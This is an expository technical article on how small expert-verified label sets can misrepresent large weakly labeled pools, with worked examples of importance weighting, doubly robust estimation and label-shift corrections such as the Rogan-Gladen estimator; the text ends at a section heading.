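# When trusted labels do not represent the weakly labeled data they are meant to correct

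## Trusted labels, weak labels and how the two sets come to differ

A label records the answer for a case, for example that a scan shows a tumor, a comment is hateful or a solution is correct. Training and grading machine-learning systems takes far more labels than experts can supply. Most large datasets therefore use weak labels, which are cheap but may be wrong. They come from a small model, a hand-written rule or a hurried rater. A common remedy is to have experts verify a small number of cases, treat those labels as correct, and use them to estimate and repair the errors in the rest. The verified cases form the trusted set, and many papers call their labels gold labels. The much larger set with only weak labels is the pool.

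*Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision* (Veit, Alldrin and colleagues, 2017) used datasets of typical size: a pool of about nine million pictures from the Open Images collection, labeled by an automatic image classifier, and a trusted set of about 40,000 pictures whose labels people had checked. Using a trusted set to correct weak labels depends on the weak source making much the same errors in both sets. Often it does not, because people tend to verify cases that are cheap to check, clear or already at hand.

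### Notation and the usual assumption

Each case has an input x, a true label y and a weak label ỹ. The indicator S is 1 if someone verified the case and 0 otherwise. The analyst sees x and ỹ for every case, but y only where S = 1.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a current form of this design, in which a large language model (LLM) grades the outputs of other models and people grade a small calibration set, which serves as the trusted set. One correction, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average mark over the large set and subtracts its average error in the small one. The result is unbiased at any sample size, but the proof assumes that each case is selected for the small set independently, with a probability that does not depend on the true label or the judge's mark. With inputs included, the condition is that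 P(S = 1 | x, y, ỹ) is the same for every case. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random", which here means that the trusted set is a random sample of the pool.

Methods for training on noisy labels usually assume that trusted and untrusted examples come from the same distribution, except that some untrusted labels are corrupted. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, define the trusted examples as draws from the true data distribution p(x, y), and the untrusted ones as draws from p(x, y) with some labels corrupted. Their experiments met this assumption because they sampled the trusted examples from a dataset and artificially corrupted labels in the rest. Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019), in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, objected that such methods succeed only if the clean and noisy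 data share a distribution, whereas in more realistic cases p(x) or p(y | x) differs between them.

### A running example

Suppose a weak grader, say a small language model, marks 10,000 examination answers as correct or incorrect. It mismarks 5% of the 6,000 easy answers and 30% of the 4,000 hard ones. Teachers then verify 500 of the answers, mostly easy ones. (The 500 count as part of the pool here, which keeps the numbers round.)

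| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the pool | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong marks in the pool | 300 (5%) | 1,200 (30%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Answers verified | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong marks expected among them | 22.5 | 15 | 37.5 (7.5%) |

Treating the 500 checked answers as a random sample gives an estimated error rate of 7.5% for the grader, half the true rate of 15%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2% to 9.8%, which excludes the true rate. Checking more answers in the same proportions makes the result more misleading, because the interval narrows around the same wrong estimate. With 4,500 easy and 500 hard answers, it would run from about 6.8% to 8.2%.

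A short identity gives the size of the miss. Let E equal 1 when the weak label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

P(E = 1 | S = 1) − P(E = 1) = Cov(E, S) / P(S = 1).

The left side is the error rate in the trusted set minus the error rate in the pool. In the example, the covariance is −0.00375 and the teachers verified 5% of the answers, so the difference is −0.075, which means the trusted set's error rate is 7.5 percentage points too low. An unrepresentative trusted set misstates the error rate only if verification and weak errors are correlated. If the grader had been equally bad on easy and hard answers, the teachers' preference for easy ones would not have biased this estimate. For a given correlation between E and S, the difference grows as the verified share shrinks, which is a problem because trusted sets are small by design.

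### Why verified cases are seldom a random sample

The plainest reason the two sets differ is that trusted labels for hard problems are expensive. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators grade model-written solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, step by step. Grading 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in all, took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution. The money spent on one such label would pay for a great many checks of school arithmetic. Although the dataset was meant to be hard, the team dropped about 40 of the 240 solutions that three models wrote to 80 problems. Some of the dropped solutions had a few long, dense steps, and these were presumably among the harder ones to annotate.

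Rater confidence also affects which examples are kept, usually after labeling, when dataset makers discard cases on which raters disagreed. *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for hate-speech detectors, began with 3,901 cases and removed 173. These were the 22 cases on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, and all other cases from the same templates. That loss is small, but agreement falls as the material gets harder. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), a study of question writing for language-understanding tests, Krippendorff's alpha (a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) was 0.67 and 0.71 on the two more challenging datasets and 0.81 and 0.77 on the others. The researchers then focused their analysis on the high-agreement portion. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May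 Not Be Fair* (2021) reports the same link between agreement and difficulty, with annotators agreeing very often on the examples that an automatic filter removed first as too easy for models.

The link between annotator agreement and difficulty varies by task. In biomedical text, *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) found a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 between annotators' agreement and a separate measure of difficulty. Raters also do not always avoid hard cases. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of physical realism in generated video, tested whether raters skipped difficult items and found no sign of it; they spent the most time on the hardest videos. It therefore makes sense to check each dataset for a preference for easy cases, and often to look for it in the cleaning procedure rather than in the raters.

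One convenient shortcut is to reuse an old trusted set for a new purpose. Evaluators who have measured a judge's error rates on one model's outputs are tempted to apply them to the next model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that if the error rates differ even moderately between the models, this distorts estimates of a single model's accuracy and distorts comparisons between models even more. Another shortcut is to build the trusted set without experts. The method in *SAP* (2024) fills its trusted set with the examples on which a trained model has the lowest loss, meaning those whose given labels the model already fits best. It chooses them because their labels are more likely to be correct, but this also selects for examples that are easy for the model.

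Finally, only some tasks come with an answer key. Much of the recent progress in open mathematical reasoning models came from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known one. This restricts the training data to problems with short, checkable answers. Pandit and colleagues point out that it also leaves the reasoning unchecked, so a model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still get the right answer. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) note in *Trust Functions* that labels are abundant for well-studied benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems, but scarce for harder targets such as AIME, an American invitational examination.

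### Four senses of "easy"

The word "easy" has several meanings in this literature. A case may be easy for people to solve, easy for people to verify when given a proposed solution, easy for the weak labeler to label correctly, or easy for the strong model trained on the labels. Cases that are easy in one sense are often easy in the others, and arguments go wrong when an author switches between meanings without noticing.

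Puzzles are the clearest case of tasks that are easier to verify than to solve. A large Sudoku may take very long to fill in, but anyone can check a filled grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Checking the answer to a question of fact, however, takes the same knowledge as giving it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 language models on nine benchmarks and found that logic puzzles and mathematics were easier to verify, relative to how hard they were to solve, than tasks of factual recall. Across benchmarks, though, accuracy at solving and accuracy at verifying rose together. The verifiers were models, so the figures do not apply directly to people, although the reasoning about Sudoku and factual recall does.

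The form of the output also affects how hard it is to check. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, but a grader has to judge every step of a written proof. Pandit and colleagues also tested 29 models as verifiers of their Olympiad-level solutions, most of which were open-ended. The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct, including steps with mistakes.

Questions that are hard for people may also be trivial for a strong model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 language models with real examinees. One set of questions was 667 from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each tried by more than 300 medical students. Of the third that the students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models. On SAT mathematics the share was 32.2%. No more than 1.3% of the questions that people found easy were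 answered wrongly by most of the models.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by difficulty using the results of thousands of models, then compared the ranking with the usual human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The correlation between the number of steps and difficulty for models was 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. Some of the mismatch has a recognizable cause. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, found that on Japanese quiz questions models struggled more than people when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, and that models had trouble with numerical answers.

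Two of these senses of "easy" matter most for correcting weak labels. Ease for the weak labeler governs E in the identity above, and ease of verification largely governs S. The estimate goes wrong in the running example because an "easy" answer there is easy in both senses. Datasets, however, usually record ease for people to solve, as a grade level or an expert's rating. The evidence from Kordi and colleagues gives little reason to trust this as a stand-in when the weak labeler is a language model.

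### Four kinds of mismatch

Under *covariate shift*, the trusted set and the pool have different input distributions, but any given input has the same label distribution in both. The running example is a case of covariate shift if the teachers recorded which answers were easy. Easy answers make up 90% of the trusted set and 60% of the pool, but at each difficulty level, the chance that an answer is correct and the chance that it receives a wrong mark are the same in both. The standard correction is importance weighting, which here gives more weight to each verified hard answer.

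Under *label shift*, the classes occur at different rates in the two sets, but each class has the same mix of cases in both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If half the answers in the pool are correct, this judge errs on 20% of the pool. It errs on 25% of a trusted set where only a quarter of the answers are correct, and on 15% where three quarters are. Its error rates within each class are the same in all three cases, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) counts as an advantage for corrections that rely on those rates.

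Labels are *missing not at random* when verification depends on the true label itself, or on something unrecorded that is related to it. Suppose 100 answers look the same in the records, but 80 are correct and 20 are incorrect. Teachers verify 40 of the correct answers but only 5 of the incorrect ones, because the mistakes are subtle and teachers set aside answers they are unsure about. Then 11% of the verified answers are incorrect, compared with 20% of all the answers. This is one way that p(y | x) can come to differ between the two sets, which is the case Luo and colleagues describe. If the teachers' hesitation had depended only on a recorded difficulty rating, the labels would be *missing at random*, and comparing answers with the same rating would remove the distortion.

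*Lack of overlap* means some kind of case in the pool had no chance of receiving a trusted label. In Open Images, people checked only the labels that the automatic classifier had proposed, so the other classes for each picture went unverified. Veit and colleagues noticed that many labels their models ranked highly were probably correct but had never been checked, and they left the unverified classes out when scoring the models. In the running example, the trusted set would contain 500 easy answers and no hard ones. The estimate would then be 5%, and the set would contain no evidence against it.

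### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels produced by much weaker ones and found that the strong models consistently became more accurate than their teachers. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise models more capable than themselves. People may be able to verify only the easier outputs of such models, and any trusted set would then leave out the harder ones, where supervision is most in doubt.

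Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its weak teacher as a share of the gain that correct labels would have brought. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap. The weak teachers' errors depended on the particular case, and Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than errors scattered evenly over the data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), strong students usually fell further short of their full ability when the weak model had learned from data unlike the data it was labeling.

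Trusted labels can still be useful when they do not match the weakly labeled data, however. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a weak teacher's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They trained the network on MATH, where correct answers were available, and then used it to select which of the teacher's answers to keep on the harder Omni-MATH. Two students of the weakest teacher recovered 91.0% and 92.5% of the improvement that correct labels would have given, compared with 83.5% and 72.5% when the selection ignored the predictions. This was despite only 69% of the kept answers being correct. The predictions got worse when the format of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

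## Reweighting trusted labels to match the pool

If the teachers in the running example recorded which answers were hard, an analyst can reweight the verified answers so that the hard ones count for 40% of the total, as in the pool, instead of 10%. Survey statisticians have long weighted respondents this way. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces the machine-learning version to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which showed how to fit a predictive model when the inputs in the sample are distributed differently from those in the population.

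### The importance-weighting identity

Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs in the pool and q(x) their distribution in the trusted set. Covariate shift means that

q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x).

In terms of selection, S may depend on x but, once x is fixed, not on the true label. Suppose the analyst wants the pool average of some loss L(x, y), such as the error indicator E. (E also depends on the weak label. If the weak source is a fixed program that sees only x, then x determines its label. Otherwise x should include the weak label as one more recorded fact.) The importance weight of an input is w(x) = p(x) / q(x), and the derivation takes three steps:

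1. The average of w(x) L(x, y) over the trusted distribution is Σ w(x) L(x, y) q(x) q(y | x), summed over all x and y.
2. Under covariate shift, p(y | x) can replace q(y | x), which gives Σ w(x) L(x, y) q(x) p(y | x).
3. Since w(x) q(x) = p(x), this equals Σ L(x, y) p(x) p(y | x), the average over the pool.

The last step also needs overlap, which here means that q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is.

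In the running example, easy answers get a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and hard answers get 0.4/0.1 = 4. The 22.5 wrong marks expected among the verified easy answers then count as 15, and the 15 expected among the hard answers count as 60. The total is 75 out of 500, or 15%, which is the grader's true error rate.

By Bayes' rule, an equivalent formula based on the chance of verification is w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x). The teachers verified 5% of all answers, 7.5% of the easy ones and 1.25% of the hard ones. The weights are therefore 5/7.5 = 2/3 for easy answers and 5/1.25 = 4 for hard ones, as before. This form is convenient when whoever built the trusted set recorded the sampling rule, because the analyst can then calculate the weights exactly instead of estimating them.

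### Estimating the weights

With a few recorded categories, such as easy and hard, the analyst only has to count. Counting breaks down when x is a text or an image, since hardly any two cases are the same. One solution is to train a classifier to tell trusted cases from pool cases. Suppose its training data hold n trusted cases and N pool cases, and it gives an input the probability c(x) of coming from the pool. Then

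w(x) = (n / N) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

The running example has 6,000 easy answers in the pool list and 450 in the trusted list, with verified answers counted in both. The odds that an easy answer comes from the pool list are 13.3 to 1, and multiplying by 500/10,000 gives a weight of 2/3. The method needs accurate probabilities, which many classifiers do not give without adjustment. It is also a bad sign if a classifier separates the two sets perfectly, because this suggests that they do not overlap.

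Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, warn that estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and dividing one by the other tends to perform poorly, because estimating a density is itself hard. Their method, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), fits the ratio directly. It chooses the weight function w(x) that brings w(x) q(x) as close as possible to p(x) under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In practice, it maximizes the average of log w(x) over the pool while holding the average weight in the trusted set at 1.

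Kernel mean matching, an older direct method, chooses weights that give the trusted set the same average features as the pool. If the only feature is whether an answer is hard, the weights must raise its average from 10% to 40%, so hard answers again get a weight of 4. The kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, lets the method match a very large set of features at once. Neither method needs labels from the pool.

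Both become harder to use when the inputs are complex. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a circular problem in which good weights for images require features from a well-trained network, but training that network well requires good weights. Using features from a network trained without weights helped only slightly, because those features were biased toward the training data. The paper's method therefore alternates between the two tasks, recomputing the weights for each small batch of training data from the network's current state.

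### What the weights cost

Weighting removes bias but adds variance, because a few cases come to carry much of the estimate. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where both sums run over the trusted cases. It equals n when all the weights are the same. In the running example the weights sum to 500 and their squares to 1,000, so the 500 labels are worth 250. If the teachers had verified 495 easy answers and 5 hard ones, the weights would be about 0.61 and 40, and the 500 labels would be worth about 31. The estimate would still be right on average, but every wrong mark among the five hard answers would add 8 percentage points to it. There is a 17% chance that none of the five has a wrong mark, and the estimate would then be around 3%.

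Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, tied this cost to the distance between the two distributions. Let

d₂ = Σ p(x)² / q(x),

which is the exponential of a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order two. Over the trusted distribution, the weights have mean 1 and mean square d₂, so their variance is d₂ − 1 and the effective sample size is about n / d₂. With 450 easy and 50 hard answers, d₂ = 0.36/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 = 2, which halves the sample. Cortes and colleagues also showed that if no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true loss of a fixed model exceeds its weighted estimate by at most

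√(2 d₂ log(1/δ) / n) + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n).

They proved a lower bound that also grows with d₂, so a cleverer proof could not remove the dependence.

Overlap alone does not keep d₂ small. In one of their simulations, the training and target inputs both came from bell-shaped clusters, which overlap everywhere in principle. The weighted classifier learned well when the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, but at 0.3 times its error was still near 50% after 5,000 training points. For distributions of this shape, the weights have finite variance only if the width ratio is above about 0.71. A trusted set of mostly typical cases resembles the narrow clusters, because its few unusual members receive very large weights.

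Effective sample size is a rule of thumb that accounts for the larger weights on the hard answers but not for their greater variance. With 450 easy and 50 hard answers, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, the same as a random sample of about 180 answers would give. The 95% interval, about 9.8% to 20.2%, is more than twice as wide as the unweighted interval, but it includes the true rate.

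Analysts often shrink large weights and accept some bias in return. Kimura and Hino describe two ways to do this. One raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other replaces each weight with p(x) / ((1 − λ) q(x) + λ p(x)), which can never exceed 1/λ. A cruder option is to cap the weights. In the running example, capping the weight of 4 at 2 and rescaling lowers the estimate to 11.25%, which brings back half of the original bias. In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping changed nothing until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Replacing each weight with the average of the weights close to it in size worked better.

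### Adding a weighted correction to a model's predictions

The trusted set can also train a model that predicts, for any input, the chance m(x) that the weak label is wrong. Averaging its predictions over the pool avoids large weights, but any systematic mistake in the model passes straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator starts from this average and adds a weighted average of the model's misses on the trusted cases:

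(1/N) Σ m̂(x) over the pool + (1/n) Σ ŵ(x) (E − m̂(x)) over the trusted set.

The hats mark estimated quantities. If every weight is 1, the formula has the same form as prediction-powered inference. Under covariate shift, and with both components fitted on separate data, the expected error of the result is the average over the trusted distribution of

(ŵ(x) − w(x)) · (m(x) − m̂(x)).

This is a product, so it is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right, no matter how bad the others are. The table gives its value for the running example, where the true chances of a wrong mark are 5% and 30% and the true weights are 2/3 and 4.

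| Predicted chance of a wrong mark (easy, hard) | Weights used (easy, hard) | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 2/3, 4 | 10% | +5 | 15% |
| 5%, 30% | 1, 1 | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| 5%, 20% | 0.8, 2.8 | 11% | +2.8 | 13.8% |
| 10%, 10% | 1, 1 | 10% | −2.5 | 7.5% |

The third row is the most realistic because both components are somewhat off. The predictions alone would miss by 4 percentage points and the weights alone by 3, but the combination misses by 1.2. In the last row, neither component accounts for difficulty, and the estimate is no better than the unweighted one.

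*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the method to hospitals, where two mismatches occur together. Doctors order a diagnostic test for only some patients, so the others have no label. The hospital that wants to use a prediction model also has different patients from the one that supplied the labels. Each labeled patient's weight is therefore a product of two factors, one for the difference between the hospitals and one for the chance of having the test. Ulichney and Coston estimated both with logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. The remaining bias is again made of products of errors, so the components can converge fairly slowly. If each component's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the products shrink faster than n^(−1/2), and ordinary confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

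They tested the estimator on real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, in which older patients were at higher risk and less likely to have a label. At the three hospitals whose patients differed from the source hospital's, the doubly robust estimate had the least bias, and methods that corrected only one of the mismatches could be very inaccurate. The doubly robust estimate's advantage in total error was less consistent. At one hospital, a method that corrected only the difference between hospitals did about as well, and at another, the intervals were too wide to rank the methods.

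### Weights in the training of large networks

Besides estimating a fixed grader's error rate, the weights can be used to train a model on the trusted cases, by multiplying each case's loss by its weight. The identity is less useful for this. Shimodaira showed that, in large samples, the ratio p(x) / q(x) is the best weight when the model cannot express the true relation between x and y, and that equal weights are best when it can. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large neural network can fit every training case, so it does not have to accept larger errors on some cases to reduce errors on others.

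*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that the weights do lose their effect in such networks. Byrd and Lipton trained image networks on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs from the CIFAR-10 image collection, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly changed the share of test pictures that the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share no longer followed the weights. On an average test picture, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

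The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. But that took more than 100 passes over the training data, and practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so weights may still matter in ordinary use. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Leaving out some cases of one class had a lasting influence on the network's predictions, and Byrd and Lipton suggest such subsampling as an alternative to weights when the training set is large enough, but few trusted sets are. In the running example, matching the pool's proportions would mean keeping all 50 hard answers and only 75 of the 450 easy ones.

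Byrd and Lipton weighted cases by class, so their experiments concern label shift, but the explanation for their results also applies to covariate shift. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, further training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making the network's outputs more extreme. A linear classifier trained this way approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest cases on either side. Giving a case a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and extra copies do not move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalized this reasoning in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, with results that also cover nonlinear networks under certain conditions.

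Later papers disagree about how general the problem is. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as a case moves away from the decision boundary, so the nearest cases dominate training. With a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the distance, the weights kept their effect even in networks that fitted all the training data. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

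Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) are more pessimistic in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) They studied a broad class of methods, including ones that repeatedly shift weight toward whichever group the model does worst on. For linear models and very wide networks, they proved that these methods produce a model close to the unweighted one if training continues until the model fits the data. Regularization changed this only when it was strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Zhai and colleagues allow that new loss functions might help.

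Small trusted sets are often too small to retrain a whole network, and a common compromise is to retrain only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights do work there but need to be larger than usual. Let π be the share of the rarer of two classes, r = (1 − π)/π the usual weight for that class, and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training cases. For squared loss and bell-shaped classes, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

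r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected one is 7. Once δ exceeds 2π, no weight equalizes the two error rates. The formula covers only class weights, but it gives a reason to distrust the plain ratio whenever the trusted set is not much larger than the number of parameters fitted to it.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) offers an explanation of why weights help early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the network first learns distinctions supported by many examples.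 Suitable weights even out the pace, but training reaches the same end point with or without them. Stopping early can therefore preserve the benefit, but a validation set drawn from the same easy cases would be a poor guide to when to stop.

### Inputs that look alike but differ in difficulty

The identity compares cases with the same x, and which cases those are depends on the features x includes. Suppose the only feature recorded in the running example is length, not difficulty. Suppose also that 80% of the hard answers and 20% of the easy ones are long, and that the teachers favor easy answers exactly as before. Two long answers now have the same x even if one is easy and the other hard.

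Long answers make up 44% of the pool and 26% of the trusted set, so they get a weight of 1.69, and short ones get 0.76. The weighted estimate is 8.8%, barely better than the unweighted 7.5%, even though length is a fairly good guide to difficulty. Only 40 of the 130 long answers the teachers verified are hard, compared with 3,200 of the 4,400 in the pool, so a long answer has a 13% chance of a wrong mark in the trusted set and a 23% chance in the pool. Covariate shift therefore holds in these data when x is difficulty but not when x is length. This problem can't be detected from the weights, because their effective sample size is about 428, well above the 250 of the correct analysis.

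Unrecorded difficulty does not by itself bias the estimate. If the teachers had chosen at random within the long answers and within the short ones, the verified answers of each length would have had the same mix of easy and hard as the pool's answers of that length, and weighting by length would have given 15%. x has to capture anything that affects both the chance that an answer is verified and the chance that its weak label is wrong.

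If x is the full text of an answer, it may well contain information about the answer's difficulty that is lost when software reduces the text to a short list of features. Fang and colleagues proved that weights computed from features match the true weights if the transformation from inputs to features is invertible, meaning that different inputs always get different features. A feature extractor that gives an easy answer and a hard answer the same features fails this condition. Richer features lower the risk, but they also make overlap worse because they distinguish cases more finely, so fewer trusted cases resemble any given hard case in the pool.

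A doubly robust estimator does not help here, because its weights and predictions both rely on the same x. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden variable that affected both the outcome and the chance of having a label, every estimator they compared became more biased as the variable's influence grew. They note that researchers cannot use the observed data to test directly whether selection depended only on recorded features, because the test would require the missing labels.

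## When the classes are balanced differently in the two sets

Weighting by input works only if a given input has the same chance of each label in both sets. That usually fails when someone chose the trusted cases by their labels. Evaluators may, for instance, build a trusted set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, to study both kinds of grading mistake, and then apply it to a pool in which most answers are wrong. The result is label shift:

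q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y),

where q again refers to the trusted set and p to the pool.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The disease causes the symptoms, so an outbreak changes how many people are ill but not what the illness looks like on an X-ray. A cough is therefore stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak. Covariate shift suits the opposite case, where the inputs cause the label. If a clinic predicts heart disease from age and smoking, and its patients become older on average, the inputs change but the risk for a smoker of a given age may not.

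### What carries over from the trusted set

Suppose we replace the grader in the running example with one that passes 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The two sets are the same size as before. Half the answers in the trusted set are right, compared with 10% in the pool.

| | Trusted set | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 250 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 250 | 9,000 |
| Right answers passed | 225 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
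| Wrong answers passed | 50 (20%) | 1,800 (20%) |
| All answers passed | 275 (55%) | 2,700 (27%) |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 82% | 33% |

Under label shift, the grader's error rates for each true class are the same in both sets, as Lipton and colleagues prove. The inputs within each class have the same distribution in both sets, and the grader's mark depends on the true label only through the input x, so the marks within each class also have the same distribution.

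By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passed answer is right depends on how common right answers are, so it differs between the two sets. This pool has so many wrong answers that the 20% of them the grader passes outnumber the right answers it passes.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let a be the share of right answers that the grader passes and b the share of wrong answers that it rejects. (Medical researchers call these the sensitivity and specificity of a test.) Let θ be the unknown share of right answers in the pool and r the pool's pass rate. Passed answers are either right or wrong, so

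r = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

In the example, this is (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%, the true share. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) warned that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

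The denominator a + b − 1, known as Youden's index or J, measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. If J is zero, the grader passes both at the same rate, and its marks contain no information about θ. If J is small, the formula magnifies every error in the numerator. With N answers in the pool and n₁ right and n₀ wrong answers in the trusted set, the variance of the estimate is approximately

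[ r(1 − r)/N + θ² a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² b(1 − b)/n₀ ] / J².

In the example, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points. Over 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about b, because most of the pool's answers are wrong and the analyst has estimated b from only 250 cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of trusted labels between the classes. Under this rule, the analyst would use about 396 labels on wrong answers and 104 on right ones, which would lower the standard error to 2.7 points.

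Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how imprecise a corrected estimate can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the correction depends on one false positive among those 32 people.

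The formula can also give impossible answers. The grader above should pass at least 20% of any large pool, so a pass rate of 15% would give θ = −7%. Edwards and colleagues note that such a result may mean the error rates do not apply to the new data. Chance can also produce it in a small sample.

### More than two classes

With k classes, the error rates form a k × k matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the weak source gives label i to a case of true class j. (Some methods for training on noisy labels use the same kind of matrix.) If the vector m holds the shares of each weak label in the pool and π the true class shares, then

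m = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹m.

Lipton and colleagues call their version black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. They work with the joint matrix, which records how often each pair of weak and true labels occurs in the trusted set, and solve for the class weights w(y) = p(y)/q(y). For the grader above, the equations are

0.45 w(right) + 0.10 w(wrong) = 0.27
0.05 w(right) + 0.40 w(wrong) = 0.73.

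The solution is a weight of 0.2 for right answers and 1.8 for wrong ones. The same weights can be used to retrain a model on the trusted cases, if its training preserves the effect of weights.

Besides label shift, the method requires every class in the pool to appear in the trusted set and the matrix to be invertible. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but a poor one makes the weights less precise. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the weights that grows as 1/σ², where σ measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. The bound also grows with the size of the true weights, so they advise building a trusted set with equal numbers in each class when the future balance is unknown. Sampling noise can make the weight of a rare class negative, in which case they set it to zero.

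In Lipton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the error of black-box shift estimation fell faster with more data than the error of a kernel method for label shift, which was too slow to run on more than about 8,000 examples. Black-box shift estimation did worse on very small datasets because they used half the labeled data to train the classifier and only the other half to measure its errors. An analyst who already has a weak grader can use the whole trusted set to measure the grader's errors.

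### Estimating the class shares by repeated adjustment

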